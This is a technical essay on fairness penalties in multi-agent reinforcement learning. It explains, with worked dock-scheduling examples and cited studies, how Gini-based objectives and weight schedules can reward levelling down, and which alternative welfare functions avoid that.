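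The four rates add up to −nG/T, which is negative whenever there is any inequality, so a small gradient descent step raises the total wait. Adding the same wait for everyone lowers the coefficient for the same reason. The effect is mild if every wait can move freely. Minimizing only the coefficient in tiny steps keeps the sum of the squared waits at 120, so all four waits would converge on 5.48 hours, for a total of 21.9 instead of 20. The effect is much worse if D's wait can't fall, because the other three then have to rise to match it.

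Gradient descent on the Gini coefficient G raises the costs of more agents when inequality is higher. In a large group, it raises the costs of roughly the lowest-cost (1 + G)/2 of the agents, which is 80 per cent of them when G is 0.6.

The min-max ratio is more lopsided. It pushes four times as hard on A as on D, and in general the imbalance equals the largest cost divided by the smallest. If A doesn't wait at all, shortening D's wait doesn't change the ratio, so training on the ratio gives no signal to help D, the worst-off firm.

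None of this happens if the total can't change. If we subtract the average rate from each firm's rate, A's wait rises exactly as fast as D's falls. A related result in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* is that if every acceptable plan matches the same number of patients, then under a technical condition the lottery that is best for the worst-off patients also has the lowest Gini coefficient.

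The measures can disagree when the number of matches varies. In one of the paper's examples, patients 1 and 2 can exchange donors, or patients 2, 3 and 4 can exchange in a ring. Always choosing the ring gives three transplants and a coefficient of 0.25. Choosing between the two by coin toss gives 2.5 transplants on average and a coefficient of 0.15, and patient 1 now has a chance of a transplant. Matching nobody would give a coefficient of 0, better than either, but the example rules this out by considering only exchanges that leave no further match possible.

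### When wasted time pays for itself

Training normally minimizes the total cost as well, which limits this effect up to a point. If the objective is the total wait plus w times the Gini coefficient, another hour of waiting for A adds 1 to the total and takes 0.05w off the Gini term, so it lowers the objective once w exceeds 20. If the objective is the total wait minus w times the min-max ratio, the extra hour takes off w/8 instead, so it lowers the objective once w exceeds 8.

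Suppose the controller can hold a truck in the yard after unloading, which costs that firm time and helps nobody, and that those hours count as waiting. On a single morning, no order of the trucks has a coefficient below 0.25, so holding trucks is the only way to lower it. The best plans are then:

| Waits (hours) | Total | Gini coefficient | Weight on the Gini coefficient | Weight on the min-max ratio |
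|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 20 | 0.25 | up to 20 | up to 8 |
| 4, 4, 6, 8 | 22 | 0.159 | 24.2 to 33.4 | 8 to 16 |
| 6, 6, 6, 8 | 26 | 0.058 | 46.6 to 84.5 | 16 to 24 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 32 | 0 | 128 or more | 24 or more |

Between the ranges for the Gini coefficient, the best plan lies between the plans in the neighboring rows. D waits eight hours in every row, so the penalty does not help the firm it was meant to help.

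A weight of 9.48 is already enough for complete equality over many mornings, because the firms can take turns. Holding trucks becomes attractive when they can't take turns, or when the learner hasn't discovered that option.

The weight at which waste becomes advantageous also falls as costs fall during training. It is T / (G + (n − 1)/n) for the Gini coefficient and the largest cost for the min-max ratio. If a faster crew halved every wait at the dock, the limit would drop from 20 to 10 for the Gini coefficient and from 8 to 4 for the min-max ratio. A weight of 15 on the Gini coefficient would be safe at first but unsafe after the improvement. This is one reason for designers to change the weight during training.

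### Benefits are safer, except at the start

Now suppose 2, 4, 6 and 8 are pallets delivered before noon. The gradient still raises A's number twice as strongly as it lowers D's, which is now desirable. Cutting D's deliveries without giving anyone else more can still improve the training objective, but only when the weight on the fairness measure exceeds 40 pallets for the Gini coefficient or 32 for the min-max ratio.

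When the resource is a benefit, the danger comes at the start, when nobody has received anything and the Gini coefficient is 0. With four agents, the first unit raises it to 0.75, and each of the next three lowers it by 0.25 if it goes to an agent that has nothing yet. If the reward is 1 per unit minus 4 times the change in the coefficient, the first unit scores 1 − 3 = −2 and the others score 2 each. A learner that plans four steps ahead sees an overall gain of 4. A short-sighted learner, or one whose random exploration seldom serves four different agents in a row, mostly learns to give nothing to anyone.

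Kumar and Yeoh (2025) describe this problem in an appendix to *DECAF*. The setup is the same as in GIFF, except that the agents also learn from a fairness reward, which is the change in a fairness measure after each allocation. They note that the zero vector, where no agent has anything, is perfectly fair and that any change from it can bring a large penalty, so agents learn to avoid useful actions. To prevent this, they start agents with small random holdings. They also note that later actions have little effect on measures such as the Gini coefficient. Once four agents have 100 units each, giving one of them another unit raises the coefficient by only 0.002, about a four-hundredth of the effect of the first unit.

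According to La Malfa and colleagues, a penalty based only on past rewards can also hold back early training, which is one reason Fair-PPO penalises the predicted gap as well.

A team can also end up with nothing even when its objective strongly discourages that. In one of the *DECAF* tests, four agents share a grid with a single job, and whoever stands on the job's square earns a point per step for 100 steps. One version of SOTO failed to learn and earned nothing, so the variance between its agents was 0, which would rank it first by that measure. Kumar and Yeoh's split method earned 88.6 points with a variance of 13.4, and FEN earned 94.9 with a variance of 1,683. The SOTO version had trained on the sum of the logarithms of the agents' rewards, which heavily penalizes zeros, and it scored worst of all the methods on that sum.

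### Teams that share in failure

Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, trained three pursuers to catch an evader, giving all three the same reward for a capture. The pursuers learned to assign roles, with two herding the evader toward the third, which made most of the captures. Grupen and colleagues measured unfairness by how much a pursuer's identity reveals about its share of the captures, with a score of 0 if it reveals nothing.

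Grupen and colleagues tried two remedies. Fair-E is a hard constraint that makes all three pursuers share one policy. Fair-ER penalizes differences between the directions the pursuers choose in the same situation, with the penalty multiplied by a fairness weight. The formulas above don't apply because Fair-ER doesn't penalize unequal captures, but too much weight had a similar effect. The researchers trained the teams for 125,000 episodes while slowing the pursuers from 1.2 to 0.4 times the evader's speed, then tested each team at fixed speeds.

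With weights from 0.1 to 0.5, the teams maintained their success rate until the pursuers' speed fell to about 0.7, and lost only a little fairness. A weight of 0.9 produced fair outcomes but lowered success, with results similar to the hard constraint's or worse. A weight of 1.0 did worse than the hard constraint. Fast pursuers can catch the evader without dividing up the work, so treating them alike does little harm, but slow pursuers need different roles, which the penalty discourages.

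A team can also score well on the measure by failing. Below a speed of 0.9, even the team with no fairness term scored well, because it caught the evader less often. Grupen and colleagues write that such agents "share equitably in failure". A hand-written strategy in which every pursuer runs straight at the evader was also very fair but seldom succeeded.

La Malfa and colleagues report a milder case in their berry game. Compared with plain PPO, Fair-PPO lowered the rewards of fast and slow agents by comparable proportions, so the slow agents, which the penalty was meant to help, also ended up with less. As in the hospital simulation, lower rewards shrink the absolute gap by themselves, which may account for some of the improvement.

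### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers debated such outcomes long before they arose in machine learning. If equality is good in itself, then making the better-off worse off improves the world in at least one respect, even when it benefits nobody. Many people find this implication absurd, and Derek Parfit named this the levelling-down objection.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods close the gap between groups by levelling down, which means making every group worse off or bringing better-served groups down to the level of the worst. Suppose a cancer screening system detects 90 per cent of cancers in one group and 70 per cent in another. A rule requiring equal detection rates would accept a system that detects 70 per cent in both, which misses more cancers in the first group and finds no more in the second.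 Reporting only the gap, now zero, hides the harm to the first group. Mittelstadt and colleagues don't rule out levelling down in every case, but they found that the field doesn't do the measurement and reporting needed to justify it. They would instead require a minimum level of performance for every group.

One reply is that equality is only one value among several. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, note that G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin defend equality as the best account of justice even when it requires levelling down, but only before justice is weighed against other values. On this view, having all four trucks wait eight hours is more equal but still a bad plan, because it wastes 12 hours. This reply works for a designer who keeps the total in the objective and gives equality a moderate weight, but it doesn't support training on an equality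 measure alone.

Another reply is to ask what is bad about a particular inequality. O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that egalitarians can't say whom their principles cover until they have explained the different ways in which inequality can be bad. If A and D sell to the same customers, A's early delivery may cost D sales. Holding A's truck back would then help D, so it wouldn't be levelling down. The waits alone don't show this, so a designer worried about it should include lost sales in the cost vector. If the firms sell to different customers, it is hard to see whom the delay would help. Other egalitarians object more to unequal treatment than to unequal outcomes. They could complain that D is always last, but that is an argument for taking turns rather than for holding trucks back.

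Hertweck and colleagues defend tests of equality between groups on different grounds. They argue that real systems always fall short of the ideal distribution, whatever it is, and that these tests check whether the errors fall more heavily on one group. They concede that a system can still pass by making more errors for everybody. Requiring minimum levels avoids this but permits large gaps above the minimum, which some people would regard as unjust. I think the concession matters more for training than the defense does, because an optimizer will reach a passing score by whichever route is easiest.

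They also retell an example of Harry Frankfurt's in which nothing is wasted. Ten people need five units of medicine each to survive, and there are 40 units. Equal shares of four units kill all ten, while giving five units each to eight people saves those eight. The equal division has a Gini coefficient of 0 and a min-max ratio of 1, while the division that saves eight people has a Gini coefficient of 0.2 and a min-max ratio of 0. Both divisions use all 40 units, so checking the total would help only if the designer counted survivors instead of units.

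### Signs in the training log

A falling Gini coefficient looks the same in a log whether the worst-off agent is gaining or the others are losing. At the dock, three different changes all bring it down:

| Policy | Smallest wait | Largest wait | Total | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 2 | 8 | 20 | 0.25 |
| All four take turns (average morning) | 5 | 5.75 | 21.5 | 0.029 |
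| Controller holds A and B | 6 | 8 | 26 | 0.058 |
| Crew starts ten hours late | 12 | 18 | 60 | 0.083 |

The largest wait falls only when the firms take turns. The quickest check on costs is therefore to track the largest one. If the Gini coefficient improves while the largest cost stays the same or rises, the system is probably levelling down. Sorting the costs and comparing them, rank by rank, with those from a run with the fairness weight at zero shows whether any position in the ranking has improved, even if a different agent now occupies it.

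It also helps to log the fairness weight above which waste improves the training objective. Calculating this limit takes only the total cost, the Gini coefficient and the number of agents, or just the largest cost for the min-max ratio. A weight above the limit doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong, because the system may have no way to waste time, but it can reveal a risk before costs start to rise.

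When the outcome being shared is a benefit, the warning signs are a total near zero, a Gini coefficient of exactly 0 and a growing share of steps in which the controller allocates nothing. Logging each agent's total separately also shows when one group's gain offsets another's collapse in the overall total.

Designers can try several fairness weights to find the point where raising the weight further noticeably reduces the total benefit. In Kumar and Yeoh's *DECAF* tests, raising the weight at first reduced the variance between agents without noticeably reducing the total. Beyond that point, further gains in equality came with a falling total, and telling whether any agent still benefited requires the per-agent figures.

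## Does changing the fairness weight during training prevent this, and what does it risk?

A weight schedule is a rule that changes the fairness weight during training. Most schedules start the weight at or near zero and raise it later, so that the policy learns the task before it is penalized for inequality. This can help a learner that would otherwise get stuck early on, but it can't help when the final objective favors making everyone badly off. Researchers have seldom tested the schedule's effect on its own.

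### Ramps, warm-ups and multipliers

A ramp raises the weight a little each round until it reaches a cap. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *F2STNet*, use one in federated learning, where several clients each train a copy of a model on their own data and a server averages the copies. The task is to forecast traffic, metro use or air quality, and the fairness weight in round t is

λₜ = min(0.2, 0.03 + 0.005t)

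The fairness weight sets how much extra influence the server gives to clients with above-average losses. It starts at 0.03 and reaches its cap in round 34. If two clients have equal amounts of data and losses of 10 and 30, the client with the higher loss gets 50.75 per cent of the influence at the start and 55 per cent at the cap. Zhang and colleagues start low because they expect too much early emphasis on fairness to slow the shared model's learning.

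A warm-up keeps the weight at zero for a set number of steps, then switches the penalty on. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train agents whose interests partly conflict. The penalty is on regret, which is what an agent would have gained by choosing a different action. Agents can't estimate regret for actions they have never tried, so they first explore widely without a penalty.

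A violation-driven multiplier, as in the hospital method of Ekpo and colleagues, starts at zero and then changes according to how far the policy violates a limit. Because the multiplier takes time to grow, the policy can train at first with little fairness penalty. But it grows fastest when inequality is worst, so the most unequal policies get the least time before the penalty becomes large.

### Why a head start can help

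The argument is clearest when agents start with nothing. The earlier controller earns 1 point per unit it gives to four agents, minus w times the change in the Gini coefficient. At w = 4, the first unit scores −2, so a short-sighted learner gives out nothing. When w is below about 1.3, the first unit scores above zero, so the learner starts giving. The second unit then scores 1 if it goes to the same agent and 1 + 0.25w if it goes to an agent with nothing, so the controller learns to spread units around even when the weight is small.

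Once the controller has learned to serve all four agents in turn, a round of four units scores 4 points at any weight, because the Gini coefficient ends where it started. Raising w to 4 then gives a learner that plans four steps ahead no reason to stop serving them. Starting with a weight of zero would teach the controller to give out units but not to spread them across agents, which is a reason to start the ramp slightly above zero.

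*The AI Economist* (2020) stages training for a similar reason. In its simulated economy, four agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. A learned planner sets income taxes and shares the revenue equally among them. The planner's objective is total income multiplied by an equality score, which is one minus the corrected Gini coefficient. The agents first train without taxes. In the second phase, the highest tax rate the planner may set rises from 10 to 100 per cent over the first 54 million of 400 million samples. The limit starts low because an untrained planner sets roughly random rates, and high random taxes penalize agents for actions that would benefit them under low taxes.

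The 2021 version of *The AI Economist* also phases in the utility penalty for labor, because agents that face the full penalty from the start can learn to do nothing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a variant in which the agents first adapt to random taxes and the planner starts learning afterwards. In all of these, the schedule limits how much the planner can redistribute but leaves its objective, including the weight on equality, unchanged.

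### The final weight still sets the goal

Once a ramp raises the fairness weight to its cap, the training objective is the same as if the weight had been at the cap from the start. A learner that finds the best policy for that objective will therefore find the same one with or without the ramp. If that policy makes everyone equally badly off, the ramp only delays that outcome.

Suppose the controller can hold trucks in the yard on a single morning at the dock, and the weight on the min-max ratio rises by 1 every 1,000 training steps, up to 30. Given the thresholds worked out earlier, the best plan before step 8,000 is to hold nobody. From step 24,000, it is to hold A, B and C until all four firms wait eight hours. A constant weight of 30 would favor that plan from the first step. Capping the rising weight at 7 avoids it, but so does a constant weight of 7.

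A ramp can even move the weight in the wrong direction. The weight at which holding A becomes worthwhile equals the longest wait, which usually falls during training. Resetting the weight at every step to half the longest wait would keep holding A from becoming worthwhile, because each hour of holding would add 1 to the objective and take only 0.5 off. None of the schedules above sets the weight this way.

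*The AI Economist* shows the same thing with taxes. By the end of the ramp the planner could tax all income at 100 per cent and share it equally. When the researchers tried full redistribution, it gave perfect equality and very low production. The planner's objective, not the staging, discouraged this outcome, because the objective multiplies equality by total income.

A schedule therefore makes a lasting difference only when the learner would otherwise get stuck. A designer can check for this by scoring the trained policy and a known alternative at the final weight, where a lower score is better. In the dock example, at a weight of 30, holding everybody for eight hours scores 32 − 30 = 2, while taking turns so that every firm waits 5.33 hours on average scores 21.33 − 30 = −8.67. A controller that takes turns over many mornings but still holds trucks is stuck, and a different schedule might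 help. If holding had the better score, the weight itself would be the problem.

### What the experiments compared

Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing a schedule. They compared their ramp with a fixed weight and simpler schedules on one traffic dataset, and the worst-off client's forecasting error was lowest with the ramp. They plot the comparison but don't state the size of the gap. Changing the starting weight, slope and cap made little difference within the range they tried, so the exact shape of the ramp may not matter much. Their main ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to measure its contribution, replaces the whole fair averaging rule with plain averaging, so it doesn't isolate the ramp's effect. A penalty on the Gini coefficient can reward making a client's forecasts worse, but their method doesn't, so their results provide little evidence about trivial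 equalisation.

Lee, Lelli and colleagues removed their fairness penalty in a game of tag. The average reward fell from 12.55 to 10.94, and total regret rose from 482 to 510. Rewards varied by about 7 between runs, so the drop in reward could easily be chance. The test also measures the effect of the penalty itself, not the effect of delaying it.

Chen, Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Post-Training Fairness Control*, trained a recommender system that offers five levels of fairness and adjusts the weight for each level during training. They measured how differently the system distributes its top ten recommendations between men and women. Averaged over the five levels, this gap was 0.229 with adaptive weights and 0.280 with static ones, while a standard accuracy score was about 4.5 per cent lower. But their update rule simplifies to

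λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η · (fairness loss at level t + 1) / (fairness loss at level t)

where t is the fairness level and η the update rate. The two losses have the same sign, so each level always gets a larger weight than the one below it. With static weights, the gap hardly differed between levels (0.278 to 0.283). A set of constant weights that rose from level to level might have done as well as the adaptive ones.

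In the hospital experiment, the work was shared far better with a multiplier that grew from zero to 20 than with a fixed weight of 30. This suggests that schedules may help, but the two versions may also have used different penalties.

A high fairness weight from the start doesn't always ruin training. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) describes a teacher program trained to choose practice environments for a student program. The teacher's reward is the student's total improvement over a set of evaluation environments, minus the fairness weight times the coefficient of variation of those improvements. When the researchers raised the weight to 10 and kept it there in a moon-landing game, the students quickly got worse, but then improved steadily in all test environments and finished ahead of every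 rival method.

Li and colleagues suggest that the early drop helped the teacher avoid larger fairness penalties later. The formula also allows for a simpler explanation. If a student improves by 5, 1 and 0 points in three environments, the total is 6 and the coefficient of variation is 1.32, so the teacher scores 6 − 10 × 1.32 = −7.2. If the student gets worse by 2 points in all three, the coefficient is 0 and the teacher gets a better score of −6. The teacher may have found a form of trivial equalisation and then moved past it without any schedule for the fairness weight. The study used one game, its "agents" were environments, and it did not compare the result with a weight that rose gradually.

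None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train the same system with a constant weight, a ramp and a warm-up that all end at the same weight, continue each run for equally long after its weight settles, and report every agent's costs.

### Habits that a late penalty may not undo

The case for this risk is mostly theoretical. At the dock, moving D's truck earlier always increases the total wait, so training during a warm-up pushes D to the back. Many learners also explore less as training continues. By the time the penalty starts, the controller may hardly ever try D anywhere else. Holding A's truck may then be the easiest way left to reduce inequality, so the warm-up could cause the outcome it was meant to prevent.

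*The AI Economist* gives some evidence against this. Its agents first learned in a tax-free economy, yet under the learned taxes equality ended 47 per cent higher than in the free market, while productivity was 11 per cent lower. But taxes move income directly, so equality can rise even if the agents don't change their habits. A dispatcher that has learned to put D last has to change its own behavior to become fairer.

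*Fair-Aurora* reports measurements from a related experiment, which penalized a network controller for taking more than its estimated fair share of a connection. When this controller competed with an unmodified one, Jain's index was 0.806, 0.854 and 0.876 for constant weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, then fell to 0.638 at a weight of 5. At that weight the penalized controller took 3.1 megabits per second and its competitor got 0.4. Two unmodified controllers scored 0.901, so none of these weights improved on having no penalty.

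The suggested explanation is that the controller has the connection to itself for the first 50 steps of each test, when no penalty applies, and may have learned to take bandwidth then and keep it. Nobody tested this explanation, and the results come from a single training run per weight. The unpenalized period falls within each episode, so a policy can learn to exploit it. A policy can't plan for a warm-up of the fairness weight in the same way, because no episode spans the whole of training.

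### Changing rewards and overshooting multipliers

Many learners estimate the long-run value of each action from stored experience. If the stored rewards already include the penalty, they go out of date when the weight changes. Suppose a step with a Jain's index of 0.5 and a target of 0.85 was stored when the weight was 2. Its penalty was 0.7, but at a weight of 20 it should be 7. Storing the task reward and the index separately, and combining them with the current weight, fixes this error, but the learner's value estimates still need time to adjust. None of the experiments above measured how much this matters, though *The AI Economist* reports that learning is unstable when taxes and behavior change together, and phases taxes in gradually for that reason.

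A multiplier can also overshoot, because it adds up past violations. With a target of 0.85, undiscounted 50-step episodes and the hospital method's step size of 0.01, an index that stays at 0.45 raises the multiplier by 0.2 per update, so it reaches its cap of 20 after 100 updates. If the policy then improves to 0.95, the multiplier falls by only 0.05 per update and needs 400 updates to return to zero. For much of that time, the multiplier may be higher than the limit requires, and high enough for the policy to gain from wasting resources.

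Ekpo and colleagues' measurements give some evidence of instability. In their strictest setting, the share of episodes that met the target dipped during training, which they attribute to the multiplier's rapid rise. All four versions recovered by 0.6 million of the 1.25 million steps. For some targets, the final multipliers also varied widely between runs.

### More settings, and a result that depends on when training stops

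A constant penalty requires choosing one number, while the ramp in *F2STNet* requires a starting weight, a slope and a cap. Zhang and colleagues found that the extra settings made little difference, but Chen and colleagues found that a faster update rate made recommendations fairer and less accurate, and that a larger starting weight made accuracy vary more between fairness levels.

With a ramp, the length of training also affects the goal. Zhang and colleagues' weight is 0.13 in round 20 and 0.2 from round 34 on, so a run that stops at round 20 has given fairness less weight than a longer run with the same settings. Stopping early can be misleading even with a constant weight, since a run in Li and colleagues' experiment that ended during the initial drop would have looked like a failure.

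Choosing the best saved model can cause the same problem. Zhang and colleagues keep the version with the lowest validation loss, the error on data held back from training. When the weight is gradually raised during training, this rule can select a model from a round when the weight was still low. Comparing only models saved after the weight has stopped changing avoids this, provided training continues long enough afterward for the policy to adjust.

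## What other methods stop a learner from equalising by making agents worse off?

A weight schedule doesn't change the final objective, so if a learner gains from waste at the final weight, it will still do so after any ramp or warm-up. Other remedies replace the fairness term, change the running totals it uses, or rebuild the learner. Replacing the fairness term can remove the incentive for waste. The other changes mostly help a learner through a bad start or let a designer correct a badly chosen weight afterwards.

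### Scores that rise whenever someone gains

The generalised Gini function sorts the agents' benefits from lowest to highest and adds them up with weights that shrink as the benefits grow:

W = Σₖ wₖ u₍ₖ₎, where w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

Here u₍₁₎ is the worst-off agent's benefit. Equal weights would turn W into the plain total, and a weight on u₍₁₎ alone would turn it into max-min fairness. One set of weights connects W to the ordinary Gini coefficient. If wₖ = (2(n − k) + 1)/n², then

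W = mean benefit × (1 − G)

This follows from the sorted formula, in which the mean times G equals Σₖ (2k − n − 1) u₍ₖ₎ / n². Subtracting that from the mean gives a sum with those weights. For firms that deliver 2, 4, 6 and 8 pallets before noon, the weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, and W is 3.75, which is the mean of 5 times 0.75.

Every weight is positive, so W rises whenever one firm delivers more and none delivers less. A ninth pallet for D raises W by 1/16, although the Gini coefficient worsens from 0.25 to 0.274. If all four firms deliver only 2 pallets, the Gini coefficient improves to 0 but W drops to 2.

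Do and Usunier (2022) point out in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings* that the plain Gini coefficient can reward waste because it divides by the total. In their application, a recommender system shows each user a fixed number of items, so the items' total exposure is constant, and minimizing the Gini coefficient of exposure is equivalent to maximizing W.

The same idea works for costs if the largest cost gets the largest weight. With wₖ = (2k − 1)/n², the score is the mean cost × (1 + G), and lower is better. At the dock it is 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 hours. Holding A's truck for an hour adds 1/16 to the score, so the controller never gains by it. Over many mornings, the score is 5.75 if A, B and C take turns and D stays last, and 5.33 if all four firms wait equally long, so the controller still has a reason to move D forward.

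Multiplying this score by n gives T + T × G, where T is the total cost. The second term penalises the Gini coefficient G with a weight of T, which shrinks as the system improves. A fixed weight can become dangerous because it doesn't shrink. A designer who wants a stronger or weaker penalty can use T + v × T × G. Raising the lowest cost worsens this score as long as v is below n/(n − 1), which is 4/3 at the dock. A v of 1 or less is safe in a group of any size.

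A positive weight on every agent also prevents an outcome that a hard limit produced earlier. Among the cost vectors (1, 9), (4, 10) and (8, 8), a limit of 0.25 on the Gini coefficient led to (4, 10), in which both agents bear higher costs than in (1, 9). A generalised Gini function can never select (4, 10). It selects (1, 9), or (8, 8) if the larger cost has more than seven times the weight of the smaller one.

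The method has two drawbacks. First, it can reduce efficiency. With four agents and the weights above, W rises even if the top firm loses almost seven pallets for the bottom firm to gain one, provided the firms keep their order. Second, it is harder to compute, because sorting creates kinks in W where an agent's weight jumps as it changes places with another. Do and Usunier smooth out the kinks and run their method on data with up to 15,000 users and items.

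Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build SOTO on functions of this kind. Besides anonymity and the Pigou-Dalton condition, they require a fair score to rise when somebody gains at nobody's expense. Without this requirement, they point out, giving everybody nothing would be as good as giving everybody 100. But a score that meets these conditions doesn't guarantee good learning. The version of SOTO that earned nothing in the shared-job test was trained on one, the sum of logarithms.

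### Alpha-fair learning on two shared-resource games

The sum of logarithms belongs to the α-fair family, in which an agent with benefit x contributes x^(1 − α)/(1 − α) to the score, or log x when α is 1. An extra unit is worth x^(−α), which is always positive but shrinks as x grows. At α = 1, a unit for an agent that has 2 counts four times as much as a unit for an agent that has 8. At α = 2, it counts sixteen times as much.

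In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) trained agents on this objective in two games. In Common Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them unpicked. In CleanUp, apples grow only while some agents clean a river, which earns the cleaners nothing directly. All agents maximized the same α-fair score. The training method divides each agent's expected gain from an action by a power of its expected total, so gains count for less when an agent is doing well. It updates the agents one at a time in random order.

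In Common Harvest, the α-fair agents had a lower Gini coefficient than agents trained on the total, and they collected slightly more apples. In CleanUp, the coefficient was also lower and the number of apples was about the same, so greater equality did not come from a smaller harvest in either game. The small gain in apples has more to do with learning than with the objective, because agents trained perfectly on the total would collect at least as many apples as any others. An older method based on the logarithmic score, FMAPPO, matched or beat the new ones in several comparisons. The shaded bands in the published curves show fluctuation within a stretch of training, not differences between runs.

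Values of α above 1 made training unstable. As α rises, the worst-off agents dominate the objective. If one of them explores badly, every agent's learning signal becomes erratic. Xu and colleagues suggest smaller policy updates as a partial fix.

Their theory requires positive rewards, so it doesn't apply to costs directly. A designer can instead minimise the sum of x^(1 + α) over the agents' costs x, which for α = 1 is the sum of squared costs. Extra waiting always raises that sum. At the dock, the best plan over many mornings gives D an average wait of 6.86 hours and the others 4.57 each, for a total of 20.57 and a Gini coefficient of 0.083. This corrects the inequality less than the generalised Gini function does.

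### Multiplying fairness by efficiency

Like mean × (1 − G), the planner's objective in *The AI Economist* is a product. It uses the corrected Gini coefficient, which gives the richest agent a weight of exactly zero, so an extra dollar raises the score unless it goes to that agent.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) grades language models as allocators by multiplying fairness by efficiency. The model under test hands out questions one at a time to twelve smaller language models of very different ability, and the benchmark treats each question as an opportunity to work. There are 63 sequences of 50 questions, and the stronger recipients stay stronger throughout a sequence. Fairness is 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got. Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of the answers, which depends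 on their length.

An allocator that split its tasks equally among recipients that all failed would have a fairness of 1 and an efficiency of 0, so it would score 0. An allocator that assigned nothing would also score 0, if a return on no spending counts as zero. Adding the two terms instead would give both allocators credit for their equality.

Shi and colleagues compared 20 models from 2025 with simple rules:

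| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next task to the recipient with the fewest so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Only recipients with the highest returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-ranked model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

The rule that ignores fairness ranked above every model. Its fairness was 0.25, the same as if three of the twelve recipients shared all the tasks equally and nine got none. Multiplying efficiency by fairness therefore prevents collapse, but high efficiency can still outweigh severe inequality. Squaring the fairness factor would rank this rule much lower, but the score would no longer be guaranteed to rise with every gain. In the pallet example, giving D a ninth pallet would lower the squared version of the score from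 2.81 to 2.77.

The benchmark's product doesn't have that guarantee either, because it computes fairness from task counts and efficiency from results. Another successful task for a busy recipient can lower the score. Shi and colleagues didn't train the allocators on the score, so their results don't show what a learner trained on it would do. They found that a prompt threatening penalties for high inequality raised fairness by 0.08 and the score by 1.52 on average across ten models, while efficiency fell.

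Scores that multiply efficiency by fairness need care when the outcome is something to minimize, such as waiting time. If efficiency is defined as one divided by the total wait T, multiplying it by 1 − G gives the same ranking as minimizing T/(1 − G). The table compares T/(1 − G) with the two safer scores, and lower is better in every column.

| Average waits (hours) | Mean × (1 + G) | Sum of squares | T / (1 − G) |
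|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 (fixed order) | 6.25 | 120 | 26.7 |
| 4, 4, 6, 8 (A held for two hours) | 6.38 | 132 | 26.2 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 (everyone held) | 8 | 256 | 32 |
| 4, 4, 4, 8 (A, B and C take turns) | 5.75 | 112 | 23.5 |
| 5.33 each (all four take turns) | 5.33 | 114 | 21.3 |

Holding A's truck scores better than the fixed order only in the last column. If the firms can't take turns, a controller that minimizes T/(1 − G) will waste A's time.

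### Starting above zero and forgetting the past

DECAF's agents start with small random holdings, which Kumar and Yeoh call a warm start. In the shared-job game, each agent's running tally of what it has received begins between 2.6 and 3.4 units instead of at zero.

In the earlier example, the first unit scores −2 at a fairness weight of 4. If all four agents instead start with 3 units each, the first unit raises the Gini coefficient only to 0.058 and scores 0.77, so even a short-sighted learner hands it out.

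At each step, the program also multiplies every tally by a past discount, typically 0.995, and then adds whatever the agent has just received. Without the discount, later allocations would have almost no effect on the measure. The discount should also remove the artificial starting values, but slowly. In the shared-job game, a starting tally of 3 is still worth 1.8 after the full 100 steps.

Past discounting suits some fairness measures better than others. When all tallies shrink in proportion, the variance falls but the Gini coefficient doesn't change. With a discount of 0.995, a step in which nobody receives anything cuts the variance by about 1 per cent, which increases the fairness reward. DECAF's main experiments use variance, so they slightly reward idleness whenever the tallies are unequal. Kumar and Yeoh turn past discounting off for the generalised Gini function and the sum of logarithms,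 because shrinking the tallies would lower those scores at every step.

*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) is a follow-up that tests how much of the past the learner should remember. Without a discount, a tally can keep growing until the episode ends, and the policy has to learn how to act at every level it might reach. With a discount γ, a tally can't exceed the largest reward per step divided by 1 − γ. For rewards of up to 1 and a discount of 0.99, that limit is 100, however long the episode. An allocation loses half its influence after 69 steps at that discount, and after about 7 at 0.9.

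In the experiment, a controller gave two units per step to two of ten agents. Two of the ten always gained more from a unit than the others typically did, so serving only those two maximized the total. Kumar and Yeoh trained each version ten times for a million steps, on episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps. The reward put 90 per cent of its weight on the change in welfare, measured either by the worst-off agent's tally or by the sum of logarithms.

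A controller with no memory produced very unequal outcomes at every run length. One with perfect memory was effective up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 it was no fairer than the one with no memory. Controllers with a past discount kept the Gini coefficient of the undiscounted totals low at all lengths. A discount of 0.99 worked for both welfare measures, while 0.9 was enough only for the sum of logarithms.

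The perfect-memory controller may just have needed more training, because a million steps is 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000. Kumar and Yeoh note that in some runs the controller seemed to be catching up. The experiment also does not test for trivial equalisation, because the controller had to hand out both units at every step and so could not equalise agents by giving them nothing.

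Forgetting also has a drawback for fairness, because old disadvantages stop counting. Kumar and Yeoh give the example of Alice, who is alone for ten steps, and Bob, who joins later. Perfect memory gives Bob everything until he has caught up, which may be unfair to Alice, while a short memory soon ignores her head start. At the dock, with a discount of 0.9 per morning, a firm that waited longest throughout January would have almost no claim left by March.

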